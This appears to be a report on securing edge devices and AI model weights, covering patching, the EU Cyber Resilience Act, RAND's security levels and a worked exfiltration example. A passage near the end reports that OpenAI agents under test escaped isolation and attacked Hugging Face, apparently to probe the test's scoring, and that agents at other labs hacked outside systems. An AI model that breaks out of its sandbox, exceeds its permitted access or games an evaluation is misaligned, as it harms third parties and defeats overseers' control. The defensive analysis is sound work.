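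Vulnerability counts depend on how a manufacturer groups its flaws, so a different grouping can make its record look better or worse. In May 2026 Palo Alto Networks published 26 CVEs covering 75 separate issues, up from its usual monthly total of fewer than five CVEs. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) used the figure of 75, while the security blog flyingpenguin found only 23 numbered entries and one bulletin in the company's data for the day of publication.

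### Memory-safe languages

Most appliance software that has to be fast is written in C or C++, where the programmer must make sure that data fits the space set aside for it. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler adds or enforces this check. If WatchGuard had written its IKEv2 program in ordinary Rust, trying to copy an oversized identity into the 520-byte buffer would have caused an error. The attacker might have crashed the VPN service, but could not have overwritten neighbouring memory to run his own code. The same is true of the Ivanti overflow of January 2025 and probably of the one in Palo Alto's captive portal.

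The best evidence comes from Android phones, where Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of security flaws in 2019 to 24%, after its programmers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code alone, which worked because new code contains more undiscovered flaws than code that people have tested and repaired for years. A firewall maker could do the same, starting with the programs that read packets from untrusted senders.

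A memory-safe language would not have prevented Ivanti's faulty permission check or Palo Alto's careless handling of cookies, because neither was a memory error. Palo Alto's researchers found that 92% of the flaws an AI system discovered in open-source software were errors of logic or design, according to Network World's *Palo Alto Networks at Black Hat*. That share can't be applied to appliances, because many of the projects were written in languages that already prevent memory errors.

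Makers also ship a lot of code written by others. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-123633 Portfolio Status* (2026) covers two memory errors in NGINX, a widely used web server written in C, that might let an outside attacker run code. A maker that rewrote all its own programs in Rust would still have this problem until it replaced NGINX.

### Privilege separation

Privilege separation means giving each program on a device only the rights it needs. For example, the program that reads login requests does not need to change the operating system. An attacker who takes over that program gets only its limited rights and needs a second flaw to control the whole device.

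In one 2026 attack on Palo Alto firewalls, an overflow in the captive portal gave the attackers full control at once. In another, PHP2Shell gave the attackers only the web server's rights, so they also needed the Linux flaw Fragnesia to gain full control. If Palo Alto had already shipped the fix for Fragnesia, the attackers would have had to find another way to do this.

Sophos has gone further with version 22 of its firewall software. McKerchar writes that this version runs the firewall's control functions in containers, which isolate programs from one another, on a newer kernel with extra protection against memory attacks. An intruder confined to one container may still be able to read whatever passes through it, which could include employees' passwords if the container runs a VPN login service.

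### Automatic updates

Automatic updates shorten the time between a fix's release and its installation. Fortinet (2024) reports that customers upgraded only about 40,000 devices a month to FortiOS 7.2.5, even though that version fixed a serious flaw. The company then switched on automatic updates for its smaller models, and version 7.2.7 reached almost 200,000 devices in a few days. That version fixed CVE-2024-21762, an SSL VPN flaw that attackers may already have been exploiting in early 2024.

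The result is impressive, but the pledge can't have caused it, because Fortinet released version 7.2.7 in February 2024, three months before the pledge existed. The pledge may have encouraged the company to publish the figures and extend the feature.

The feature initially left out larger models and any device managed centrally with Fortinet's own software. Ministries and defence companies, the organisations that interest spies most, are more likely than small shops to have such equipment, so they benefited least. They often have good reason to test an update before installing it, because a faulty one could disconnect every office at once.

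Sophos sends small emergency fixes that need no restart, and says over 99% of its customers' firewalls receive them automatically. Ivanti's *Delivering on Our Commitment to Empower Customers with Future-Proof Solutions* describes automatic patching for gateways connected to its cloud service. Automatic patching cannot fix a flaw before the maker knows about it, so even instant updates would have come too late for most victims of the FortiGate campaign of 2022 and 2023. An attacker who took over a maker's update system could also change every customer's firewall remotely, so the maker has to protect that system extremely well.

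### Makers search their own code with AI

Since spring 2026, several makers have used AI models to look for flaws in their products before attackers find them. Palo Alto Networks began testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April and later added other models. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) says the first full scan covered more than 130 products and found most of the 75 issues the company disclosed in May. Different models found different flaws, so the company recommends using several.

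Fortinet first gave AI models only its finished software, as an outside attacker would have it, and they found few exploitable flaws. Most of the results came once the models could read Fortinet's source code, as Help Net Security's *Fortinet patches critical FortiOS flaws found with AI help* (2026) reports. In more than 100 tests across 30 product families, about 40% of the findings were real vulnerabilities, 30% were false alarms, and 30% were possible improvements but not exploitable flaws, so staff had to check every finding.

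This suggests that makers have an advantage over attackers, because they have the source code. McKerchar makes the same argument for Sophos, whose AI system reads the source code and tests possible flaws on real firewalls in an isolated laboratory. But state hackers sometimes have the source code too, as the theft from F5 showed, and they may search it with models similar to the maker's.

Fortinet also found that the models were good at comparing two versions of its software and building an attack on a flaw that the newer version had fixed. It therefore released its October 2026 updates about three weeks before it planned to publish the details. The delay gives customers time to install the updates, but it fits poorly with the pledge's aim of prompt disclosure. An administrator who doesn't know what an update fixes may put off installing it, as some of Ivanti's customers presumably did in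 February 2025. Anyone with a suitable model can also look for the changes without waiting for the details.

None of these companies has shown that AI scanning reduces attacks. Attackers exploited Palo Alto's VPN login flaw and the October zero-day after the company's first scan. The scan may have prevented other attacks, but outsiders can't measure how many. A maker could offer better evidence by testing whether its AI system can find past zero-days in the old software versions that contained them, using models whose training data didn't describe those flaws.

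### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The CRA became law in December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027. From then on, it covers every unit a company puts on the EU market, including new units of older models. Devices sold before that date are exempt from the product requirements unless the maker substantially changes them, so firewalls bought in 2026 could remain in use for years without meeting those requirements.

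The act has stricter rules for products on which other systems' security depends, which it calls "important" and divides into two classes. VPN products, routers and network management systems are in class I, and their makers may assess their own products if they fully follow recognised European standards. Firewalls are in class II and need an assessment by an independent body or a suitable European security certificate. A product's core function decides its class, so a FortiGate would presumably count as a firewall even though it includes a VPN, while a pure VPN gateway such as Ivanti's would be in class I. The easier treatment of VPN gateways is hard to justify, because their record of attacks is at least as bad as that of firewalls.

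The act requires all makers to deliver products with no known exploitable vulnerabilities, secure default settings and as little exposure to attack as possible. They must also limit the damage from a successful attack and let customers record security-relevant activity. These rules turn several of the pledge's goals into legal duties. The act also requires automatic security updates by default, but its introductory text makes an exception for products for professional networks where an update could disrupt operations, so many business firewalls may be exempt.

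Makers must also keep a list of the software components in each product and deal with flaws in them. Such a list could have helped with PHP2Shell, when Cisco needed time to find out which of its products contained the vulnerable code. Makers must give the list to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it, so customers might still have to wait to learn whether their products are affected.

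The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. They must state the end date when they sell the product. For a firewall sold in January 2028, support would normally last until at least January 2033. CISA's 2026 order requires agencies to remove unsupported devices, whereas the Act should reduce the number of devices that lose support while still in use.

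The act gives less protection to organisations that replace their gateway with a cloud service. It covers remote computing that a product needs to work, but generally not a service sold on its own. Such a service may fall under a different EU law on the security of important organisations.

### The 24-hour reports

The Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA. It must send more details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The October attacks on Palo Alto firewalls fell under this rule if the company sold the affected models in the EU, but the reports are not public.

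The rule can shorten the time in which only the maker and the attackers know about an attack. It has no effect until someone notices the attack, which took about three years in the Cisco SD-WAN case.

In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts objected that governments would collect details of flaws with no fix, which spies could steal or agencies could use for surveillance. China's two-day reporting rule shows the worry is reasonable. The EU's duty is narrower because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using, and the response team may delay sharing a report with other countries. A leak could still help other groups join an attack before customers can patch, as happened with Ivanti.

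Under the Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security or reporting duties. For Fortinet, whose turnover was about $6 billion in 2024, the maximum would be around $150 million. Authorities can also order a product off the EU market, which could cost its maker far more. The fines apply only from December 2027, so for the first 15 months there is no penalty under the act itself for breaking the reporting duty.

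In November 2025 the European Commission adopted more precise descriptions of the CRA's product classes. It also proposed building on the act's reporting system to create a single place for companies to file the incident reports that several EU laws require. The proposal did not change the act's main dates.

### Should makers pay for the damage?

Fines go to the state, so a company that loses its secrets through a faulty firewall gets nothing from them. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, but only private individuals can claim under it. A business has to rely on its contract with the vendor, and standard contracts usually limit what the vendor owes.

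Supporters of liability argue that makers save money by leaving old code in place while their customers pay for the breaches. Competition does little to correct this, because buyers can't see how many flaws a product has. In its own account of the pledge, Fortinet notes that US road deaths fell sharply after a law of the late 1960s required seat belts in cars. That comparison supports the case for liability, because carmakers had to fit the belts, while software companies can choose whether to sign the pledge and which flaws to work on.

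Opponents of liability answer that every large program has flaws, so a successful attack doesn't show that the maker was careless. Customers often share the blame, for instance when they leave a management page open to the internet. Courts would have to divide responsibility for the damage between maker and customer, often with hardly any logs as evidence. Liability could also discourage makers from looking for flaws, since a record of a known but unfixed flaw would help a customer's lawyers. That risk has grown in the past few years because AI models now find dozens of flaws at a time.

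A narrower rule would avoid some of these difficulties. In 2023 the US government proposed making software companies liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions, while protecting those that follow recognised methods of secure development. Congress has not passed such a law. Under such a rule, WatchGuard would have struggled to defend copying a stranger's message without checking its length, because programmers have known for decades how to prevent that mistake. A company that had followed good practice and missed an unusual flaw could still avoid liability.

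## RAND's security levels for model weights and what AI developers report

Governments wrote the rules and advice on edge devices for organisations of every kind, from ministries to water utilities. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) focused on AI developers and set out what they would have to do to stop increasingly capable attackers from copying their model weights.

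RAND's findings come mainly from interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. RAND combined their estimates into rough averages and did not test any company's network. It offers the results as benchmarks that security teams can adapt, not as a certification standard.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into classes by the resources they can put into one operation. It defines each security level as the protection likely to stop the matching class.

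| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | State groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
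| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than crime syndicates, but they already have access. RAND groups the two under one security level because defending against either costs about the same.

One country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run over 100 operations of the SL4 kind in a year, but only a handful of the SL5 kind. The indiscriminate FortiGate campaign of 2022 and 2023 looks more like the SL4 kind. A state that badly wanted one company's newest model could assign a whole team to that company for years. The company could then infer little about its chances from having survived the ordinary campaigns.

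### Edge devices among the 38 attack routes

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, and gives real cases of most. The last column of this table shows where the attacks from earlier sections would fit.

| Category | Number of routes | Part played by edge devices |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attackers exploit a flaw in a gateway or firewall |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | Attackers log in to a VPN with a stolen password |
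| Undermining access control | 4 | A gateway or proxy accepts a forged login |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | An administrator leaves a management page open |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | None |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | A hacked router lets an intruder read traffic |
| Physical access | 7 | None |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attackers compromise the maker of a device |
| Human intelligence | 5 | None |

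An attack through an exposed gateway usually belongs in the first category. RAND divides this category into flaws that already have a patch, flaws that are public but not fully patched, single zero-days, and a large supply of zero-days. RAND gives the SSL VPN flaws in Fortinet's FortiGate as an example of incomplete patching, because attackers used them within days of a patch. Those cases would fit better under flaws that already have a patch, since the affected customers could have installed it.

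When RAND wrote, single zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a crime syndicate with a budget of $1 million could afford some of them. RAND expects China, by contrast, to have a large supply because of its rule on reporting flaws to the state. An attacker with two zero-days might use one on the gateway and get stuck at the next barrier, but one with fifty can also break the monitoring software and the barriers behind the gateway, or avoid the gateway altogether and attack an employee's phone.

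Edge devices play no part in three of RAND's attack categories, which together contain 17 routes. That count doesn't show how often attackers use each route, but RAND warns that heavy investment against one category does not make up for gaps in another. A developer that removed every appliance from the internet could still have its weights stolen through a bribed engineer or a forgotten copy.

### What SL3 requires

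At SL2, RAND asks for hardware security keys and allows employees to work with weights only from the company's internal network or remotely through a VPN. A developer can therefore reach SL2 while keeping a VPN gateway on the internet.

RAND does not forbid the VPN at SL3, but it assumes that attackers may have zero-days or an employee's access. The developer must reach "Advanced", the third of four stages in CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, and install critical security updates on production systems within seven days. CISA's own deadline for the most dangerous flaws is three days.

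Most of the protection at SL3 comes from restricting what people can do with the weights. The developer keeps them in a few centrally managed places, on machines with no other use, and nobody can simply read the file. RAND suggests three ways for staff to work with a model:

- They can use a small set of reviewed functions, such as sending text to the model and getting text back.
- They can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out.
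- They can work freely on an isolated network in a room where no electronic storage goes in or out.

RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the server with limited output, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to make copies. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and making a full copy also requires a senior executive's approval. An intruder who entered through the gateway and took over one researcher's account would get only that researcher's restricted access.

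The server with limited output enforces an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. RAND suggests keeping the total below 1% of the size of the weights per year. Its other example figures don't fit that target. Fifty researchers each using a quota of 1 gigabyte a month could together remove 600 gigabytes a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model. A developer that copied these quotas without adding them up would have a much weaker limit than it thought.

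SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which should protect the weights even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight, because RAND expects states to have many zero-days. A hardened gateway could be part of at most one layer.

### What SL4 and SL5 require

At SL4, the developer stores weights only in a protected setup that is physically separate from everything else. This setup can be a single machine or a whole data centre. All connections to the outside pass through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. An intruder who controls the office network can send a request to the model through this hardware but cannot install a program on the machines behind it.

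The egress limit now applies to every connection and is built into the hardware, for example by using low-capacity cables. RAND suggests capping the yearly total at 5% of the size of the weights, but says the threshold needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, the cap averages about 1,600 bytes a second, which is enough text for a handful of simultaneous chats. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them very useful and inexpensive, while others said they were ineffective and would cripple legitimate work.

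They agreed much more about confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area of the chip. An administrator or intruder who controls the rest of the machine should be unable to read the weights. In 2024, RAND considered the technology for AI chips immature.

Companies have since built on it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system from OPAQUE for weights that a developer sends to a customer's data centre. The weights stay encrypted until the hardware there proves that it meets the developer's conditions. However, the proof depends on a signing key inside the chip, and the system cannot detect whether someone has extracted that key and is using it elsewhere. The public demonstration also uses simulated evidence rather than evidence from real chips.

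At SL5 the developer trains models on a completely isolated network, and at most 50 gigabytes of data may leave it each month. To serve customers, the developer keeps the weights in a new kind of hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret without releasing it. RAND knew of no such module for AI models. Staff do nearly everything in person, never alone, and armed guards protect the site.

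No edge device leads into an isolated network of this kind, so a gateway zero-day gives an attacker no direct way in. At SL3 and SL4, an intruder can still use the gateway to reach the people and systems allowed to send requests to the weights.

### Secrets that fit in a chat message

RAND extended the scheme in July 2026 to cover algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renamed the 2024 levels "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5) and added five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5). A company might aim for WSL4 but only ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights.

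Securing edge devices may matter more for protecting insights than for protecting weights. A developer can restrict weights to a few servers, but insights are in source code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. A limit on outbound data that would delay the theft of a terabyte for years would not noticeably delay the theft of a page of text. An intruder who gets from the VPN gateway to the company's chat server may find the insights he wants there.

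The main defence they recommend is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only part of the knowledge. This applies segmentation to people as well as networks, and at the higher levels it would restrict researchers' travel and everyday conversations.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) are turning SL5 from a benchmark into a standard. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* begins with measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware.

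### What the developers say about themselves

The leading developers publish much less detail than RAND's benchmarks contain. Everything in this table is self-reported, and each entry describes the company's position on the date given.

| Company and document | Self-reported aim | Self-reported protection of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announcement of its ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Stop sophisticated non-state attackers | Approval by two people, early limits on outgoing bandwidth |
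| OpenAI, post on research infrastructure, June 2024 | No RAND level given | Approval by several people, outgoing traffic only to listed addresses, internal and external testing |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do | Defined mainly by RAND's levels |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | No RAND level given | Access to the riskiest models for a small number of experts |
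| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Stop motivated non-state attackers | General information security standards |

Anthropic's aim was close to SL3 but narrower, because it left out sophisticated insiders, whom RAND includes. The policy behind it also excluded state programmes that target the company with new methods of attack. Anthropic therefore did not promise to withstand a Chinese group that specifically targeted it with a gateway zero-day. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the entry is evidence only of its position in 2025.

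Google DeepMind recommended that the whole industry adopt SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, without claiming to have reached that level itself. Meta promised protection only as far as it was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which lets the company decide how much is enough. RAND's scheme serves no purpose for models whose weights a company publishes, as Meta did with its Llama series.

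None of the commitments in the table specifically covers edge devices. Outsiders can't learn from them whether a company has a VPN gateway on the internet, who made it, or how quickly staff patch it. Google is a partial exception because its BeyondCorp papers describe how employees reach internal applications, but they don't cover how model weights are stored.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported some form of two-person approval and egress limits, which are among the most useful measures in RAND's benchmarks, but how well these work depends on the details. OpenAI's list of permitted addresses restricts where data can go, but an attacker who controls one of those destinations could still send a lot of data there. Anthropic called its bandwidth limits preliminary and did not publish the cap.

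Self-reporting has the same weakness here as in CISA's Secure by Design pledge. RAND has also studied how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators get companies to follow security rules, and found that a working system needs clear requirements, an institution able to run it, checks on compliance and a means of enforcement. The developers' documents supply some of the requirements. A company would give outsiders better evidence than its own reports if it paid an outside team to attack its weight storage and let the team publish a summary.

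### Known intrusions and how they began

The table includes incidents at AI developers, at their suppliers and in software they commonly use. It also includes two leaks of weights that required no break-in.

| Year | Organisation | What happened | How it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nvidia, which makes AI chips | The Lapsus$ group took company data | Probably stolen or tricked logins |
| 2022 | PyTorch, software for building models | Users installed a version that stole data | Malicious package in the supply chain |
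| 2022–23 | Google | An engineer copied files on AI chips and data centres | Insider |
| 2023 | Meta | The weights of the first Llama model appeared online | Leak after Meta had shared them with researchers |
| 2023 | OpenAI | An intruder read employees' discussions of AI designs | Not public |
| 2023–24 | Users of Ray, software for running AI workloads | Attackers got into models and data, and stole computing power | Ray services open to the internet |
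| 2024 | Mistral | The weights of a model appeared online | Leak by a customer's employee |
| 2024 | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | An intruder may have seen customers' login secrets | Not public |
| 2025 | Mixpanel, a supplier of OpenAI | An intruder took names and email addresses of OpenAI's customers | Phishing by text message |
| 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI's AI agents broke in | OpenAI's own test environment |

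No entry in the last column is an edge appliance, though in two cases the route is unknown. The Ray attacks are the most similar to an attack on an edge appliance. Ray's control service was meant for trusted networks and required no login, but some users left it reachable from the internet. CISA's 2023 order addresses the same mistake on devices such as firewalls and routers, but Ray ran on ordinary servers, so an AI developer that scanned only its gateways would have missed the exposed service.

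The two leaks are the only cases in the table where a complete set of weights is known to have escaped, and RAND counts the second only with hesitation. Both began with people who had been given access, so they fit RAND's concern about extra copies and insiders much better than the concern about appliances.

The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI shows that even good protection of model weights can leave a developer's insights exposed. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intruder had read messages on an internal forum but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but had not told the public.

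The attackers of Hugging Face in July 2026 were AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings that August. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of their hacking ability, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

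The agents started inside OpenAI's systems, so they did not have to get past its edge devices from outside. A firewall that blocks every unauthorised connection from outside may still let a program on the inside connect to the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their agents hacked outside systems, and Meta and Google have seen similar behaviour, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. RAND's 2024 scheme covers only human attackers, but a strict limit on outgoing data would also slow an agent that tried to copy weights.

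### Why silence is weak evidence

Attackers may have used edge appliances against AI developers even though none appear in the table. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The poor logs of edge devices make this worse. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer has no missing file to notice. A company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and may have legal or intelligence reasons too.

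If one theft in ten became public, there would be a 90% chance of hearing nothing after a state stole one model, compared with 100% if it had stolen none. A lack of public reports should therefore only slightly lower the estimated probability that a theft has occurred.

Some observers might take comfort from Chinese companies' efforts to imitate American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused several Chinese companies of this, while China rejects claims that its developers have used distillation unfairly (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). In November 2026, a joint inquiry by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partners concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security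 Committee, 2026).

A company with stolen weights would have less reason to distil the model. But an intelligence service might keep stolen weights secret, so the companies that distil models may never learn of them. Distillation is also one of RAND's 38 routes, and taking edge devices off the internet does not prevent it, because the attacker uses the service that the developer sells.

### Khanna's letters

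On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for a description of their defences.

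Khanna wrote that a theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI at the click of a button, and that a hostile group with an advanced model could endanger humanity. Alper notes that few cases of stolen weights are known. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

Full answers would be valuable even if they included no successful thefts. A list of failed attempts by entry route would show whether attackers most often try gateways, employees or suppliers, which can't be determined from the public record. But the companies don't have to answer the letters, and they can report only the attempts they noticed. A developer with good monitoring might report dozens of attempts and look worse than one that had recorded none.

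### Can a company withstand a top-tier state?

RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND took a position between them, writing in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" but that companies could reach it with new hardware and probably with help from the national security community.

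Pessimists can point to breaches of organisations that were better protected than any AI company. US intelligence agencies have lost secret hacking tools, and Stuxnet used at least four zero-days to reach Iran's nuclear programme. Isolation can fail too. The security company ESET has identified 17 sets of malware, all suspected to come from states, that crossed into isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years. One expert told RAND that secret government networks accidentally communicated with the internet about 300 times a year.

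Optimists argue that weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are very large and almost nobody needs to read them. Staff and customers need only the model's answers. RAND compares weights with the master keys that certify websites, which their owners keep in security modules. But a module that prevents copying may not prevent misuse. In 2011 attackers broke into two companies that issue website certificates and produced false ones. An attacker could likewise use a protected model without obtaining its weights.

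Several people involved in the work on SL5 think companies can reach it soon. Thiergart said in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that her task force wanted to give American AI companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years. The group now has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Lisa Thiergart* describes the aim more cautiously, as making it more likely that leading developers are protected against state attacks by 2028.

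Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wants the government to take part. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. He expects the programme to protect against the overwhelming majority of attackers, and to make it possible to protect against the strongest states if the country decides it needs to.

The cases pessimists cite are good evidence that a determined state can get into almost any network. They are weaker evidence that it could take a terabyte out of a network that strictly limits outgoing data, since most of the famous thefts involved much smaller files. But optimists have yet to show a commercial AI service running at SL5. The disagreement is partly about what companies will accept, because the measures that would help most also slow research and make a model harder to sell.

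A developer can replace a VPN gateway in months, but a data centre built around isolated storage takes years, which is why Thiergart and colleagues put construction and hardware first. A company that wants the option of SL5 in 2028 would already need to be ordering some of that hardware.

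## A worked example: what closing the edge does for stored model weights

No state is publicly known to have stolen an AI developer's model weights by breaking in through a gateway. This section therefore uses an invented company to show where the measures against edge attacks would hinder a thief and where they would make no difference.

### The company and its network

Suppose a company has trained a language model with one trillion parameters. It stores each parameter as one byte, so the weights fill one terabyte (1 TB). It runs four systems:

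- The office network connects the employees' laptops, the chat and source code servers, and the identity provider that handles logins. Staff at home come in through a VPN gateway, and a firewall stands between the office and the internet.
- The training cluster is a group of AI computers that the company rents from a cloud provider. Researchers start jobs on it from their laptops.
- The weight store is a storage service beside the cluster. It contains the finished model and older copies saved during training.
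- The inference service answers a million customers a day. Its servers load the weights into memory and send text back over the internet.

An outside thief has to get through five stages. He needs control of a device or program inside the network, credentials that the weight store accepts, and a machine with a network path to the store. He then has to copy the files and transfer 1 TB of data to his own computer. Some thieves start at a later stage. For example, an employee already has credentials, and an intruder on an inference server finds the weights in that server's memory.

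### Six measures against five stages

The table rates each measure separately. The ratings are judgements based on how the measures work and how they have performed in real attacks.

| Measure | Entry | Credentials | Weight store | Copying | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management interfaces hidden on an isolated network | Some: outsiders can't reach flaws in the administration pages | Some: passwords saved on the firewall are harder to get | Some: an intruder can't easily rewrite internal firewall rules | None: permissions on the store stay the same | Some: an intruder can't easily switch off outgoing filters |
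| No SSL VPN (IPsec with certificates instead) | Some: strangers can reach less code, though IKEv2 programs have flaws too | Some: a stolen password fails without a certificate | None: an intruder on the gateway has the same access as before | None: the same accounts can read the files | None: the change affects incoming connections |
| Zero-trust access | Some: there is no VPN gateway to attack, but strangers can reach the proxy | Strong: a stolen password fails without an approved device | Strong: a user reaches single applications, not the whole network | Some: the proxy can demand extra checks before anyone reads weights | None: an approved user can send out any amount |
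| Supported and patched devices | Some: updates fix known flaws, not zero-days | Little: fewer hacked gateways collect logins | Little: internal firewalls have fewer known flaws | None: reading the files takes permission, not a flaw | None: patches don't limit outgoing data |
| Segmentation | None: it starts to work after the break-in | Little: an intruder can reach fewer servers that hold logins | Strong: the gateway has no direct path to the store | Some: only a few machines can open the files | Some: the store has no direct path to the internet |
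| Better-built products | Some: they have fewer flaws, but buyers can't count them | Little: privilege separation protects some stored secrets | Little: internal firewalls have fewer flaws too | None: a well-built product still accepts a valid login | Little: better logs may reveal the transfer |

Closing the edge helps mostly by making it harder for a thief to get in. Once a thief is inside, only zero-trust access and segmentation help much, and their effect depends on the path the thief takes. Segmentation confined the attackers at the Dutch defence ministry to one research network, while the PHP2Shell intruders took over an internal management server in under 90 minutes. At this company, researchers have to reach the cluster and the cluster has to read the weight store, so segmentation can narrow the path to the weights but can't close it. A thief who controls a researcher's laptop can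 follow that path, and the laptop passes the zero-trust check because it is an approved device.

Little in the table hinders copying or removing the weights. Firewalls and gateways mainly control entry to the network, while permissions set on the store itself control who can read the weights.

### How the entry routes combine

Suppose a state group spends a year trying to get into the company. If its chance of success by each route is p1, p2 and so on, and the routes are independent, its chance of failing on all of them is the product of the separate chances of failure. The chance that at least one route works is therefore

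P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)...

All the probabilities in this table are invented, apart from the totals, which follow from them.

| Route | At the start | Without the appliance route | After the attacker switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge appliance | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Stolen session or infected laptop | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Software supplier | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Insider | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | 5% | 5% | 5% |
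| Inference server | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| **At least one works** | **57%** | **38%** | **52%** |

At the start, P = 1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 57%. Closing the appliance route removes the 0.70 factor and lowers P to 38%. P falls by 19 points rather than 30 because the group would sometimes have got in by another route.

The last column assumes that the group puts the effort it would have spent on the gateway into the remaining routes, which removes most of the gain. Even this is generous to the defender, because the zero for the appliance route assumes that nothing on the internet has replaced the gateway. If the company installs an access proxy with a 10% chance of a successful attack, the total is 44% before the group shifts its effort and returns to the original 57% afterwards.

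How readily a real group would switch to another method depends on the group. RAND points out that states build attack tools once and use them many times, so another operation costs them far less than developing the attack. But recruiting an employee is slower and riskier than sending a packet to a gateway. A group that breaks into whatever is easy, like the one behind the FortiGate campaign, would probably leave this company alone. The 38% figure is the better guide to that kind of attacker, and the 52% figure to one with orders to get this company's model.

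The calculation shows how routes combine, but it doesn't estimate any real developer's risk, because nobody has measured these probabilities. The routes also aren't independent, because a stolen signing key, for example, could open both the VPN and the cloud account. However the routes are linked, P must lie between the largest single probability and the sum of all the probabilities. That range is 30% to 75% at the start and 20% to 45% without the appliance route, before any switching. The two ranges overlap, so a small difference between two such totals means little.

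RAND's estimates of what attackers can do apply to a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts. If a route works 5% of the time, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Getting in is also only the first stage. Suppose one intruder in 20 completes the theft. The chance of losing the weights is then 2.8% at the start and 2.6% once the company has removed its appliances and the group has switched routes. If the company instead keeps the appliances and halves the intruder's chance of getting the data out, the chance of losing the weights drops to 1.4%. A single success rate for all intruders is too simple, since an insider has fewer stages to pass, but a barrier near the weights does protect against several routes at once.

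### How long one terabyte takes to leave

One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), a common speed for an office connection, the weights take 8,000 seconds to transfer, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), they take 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. An egress limit slows the transfer by capping the rate at which data can leave the network.

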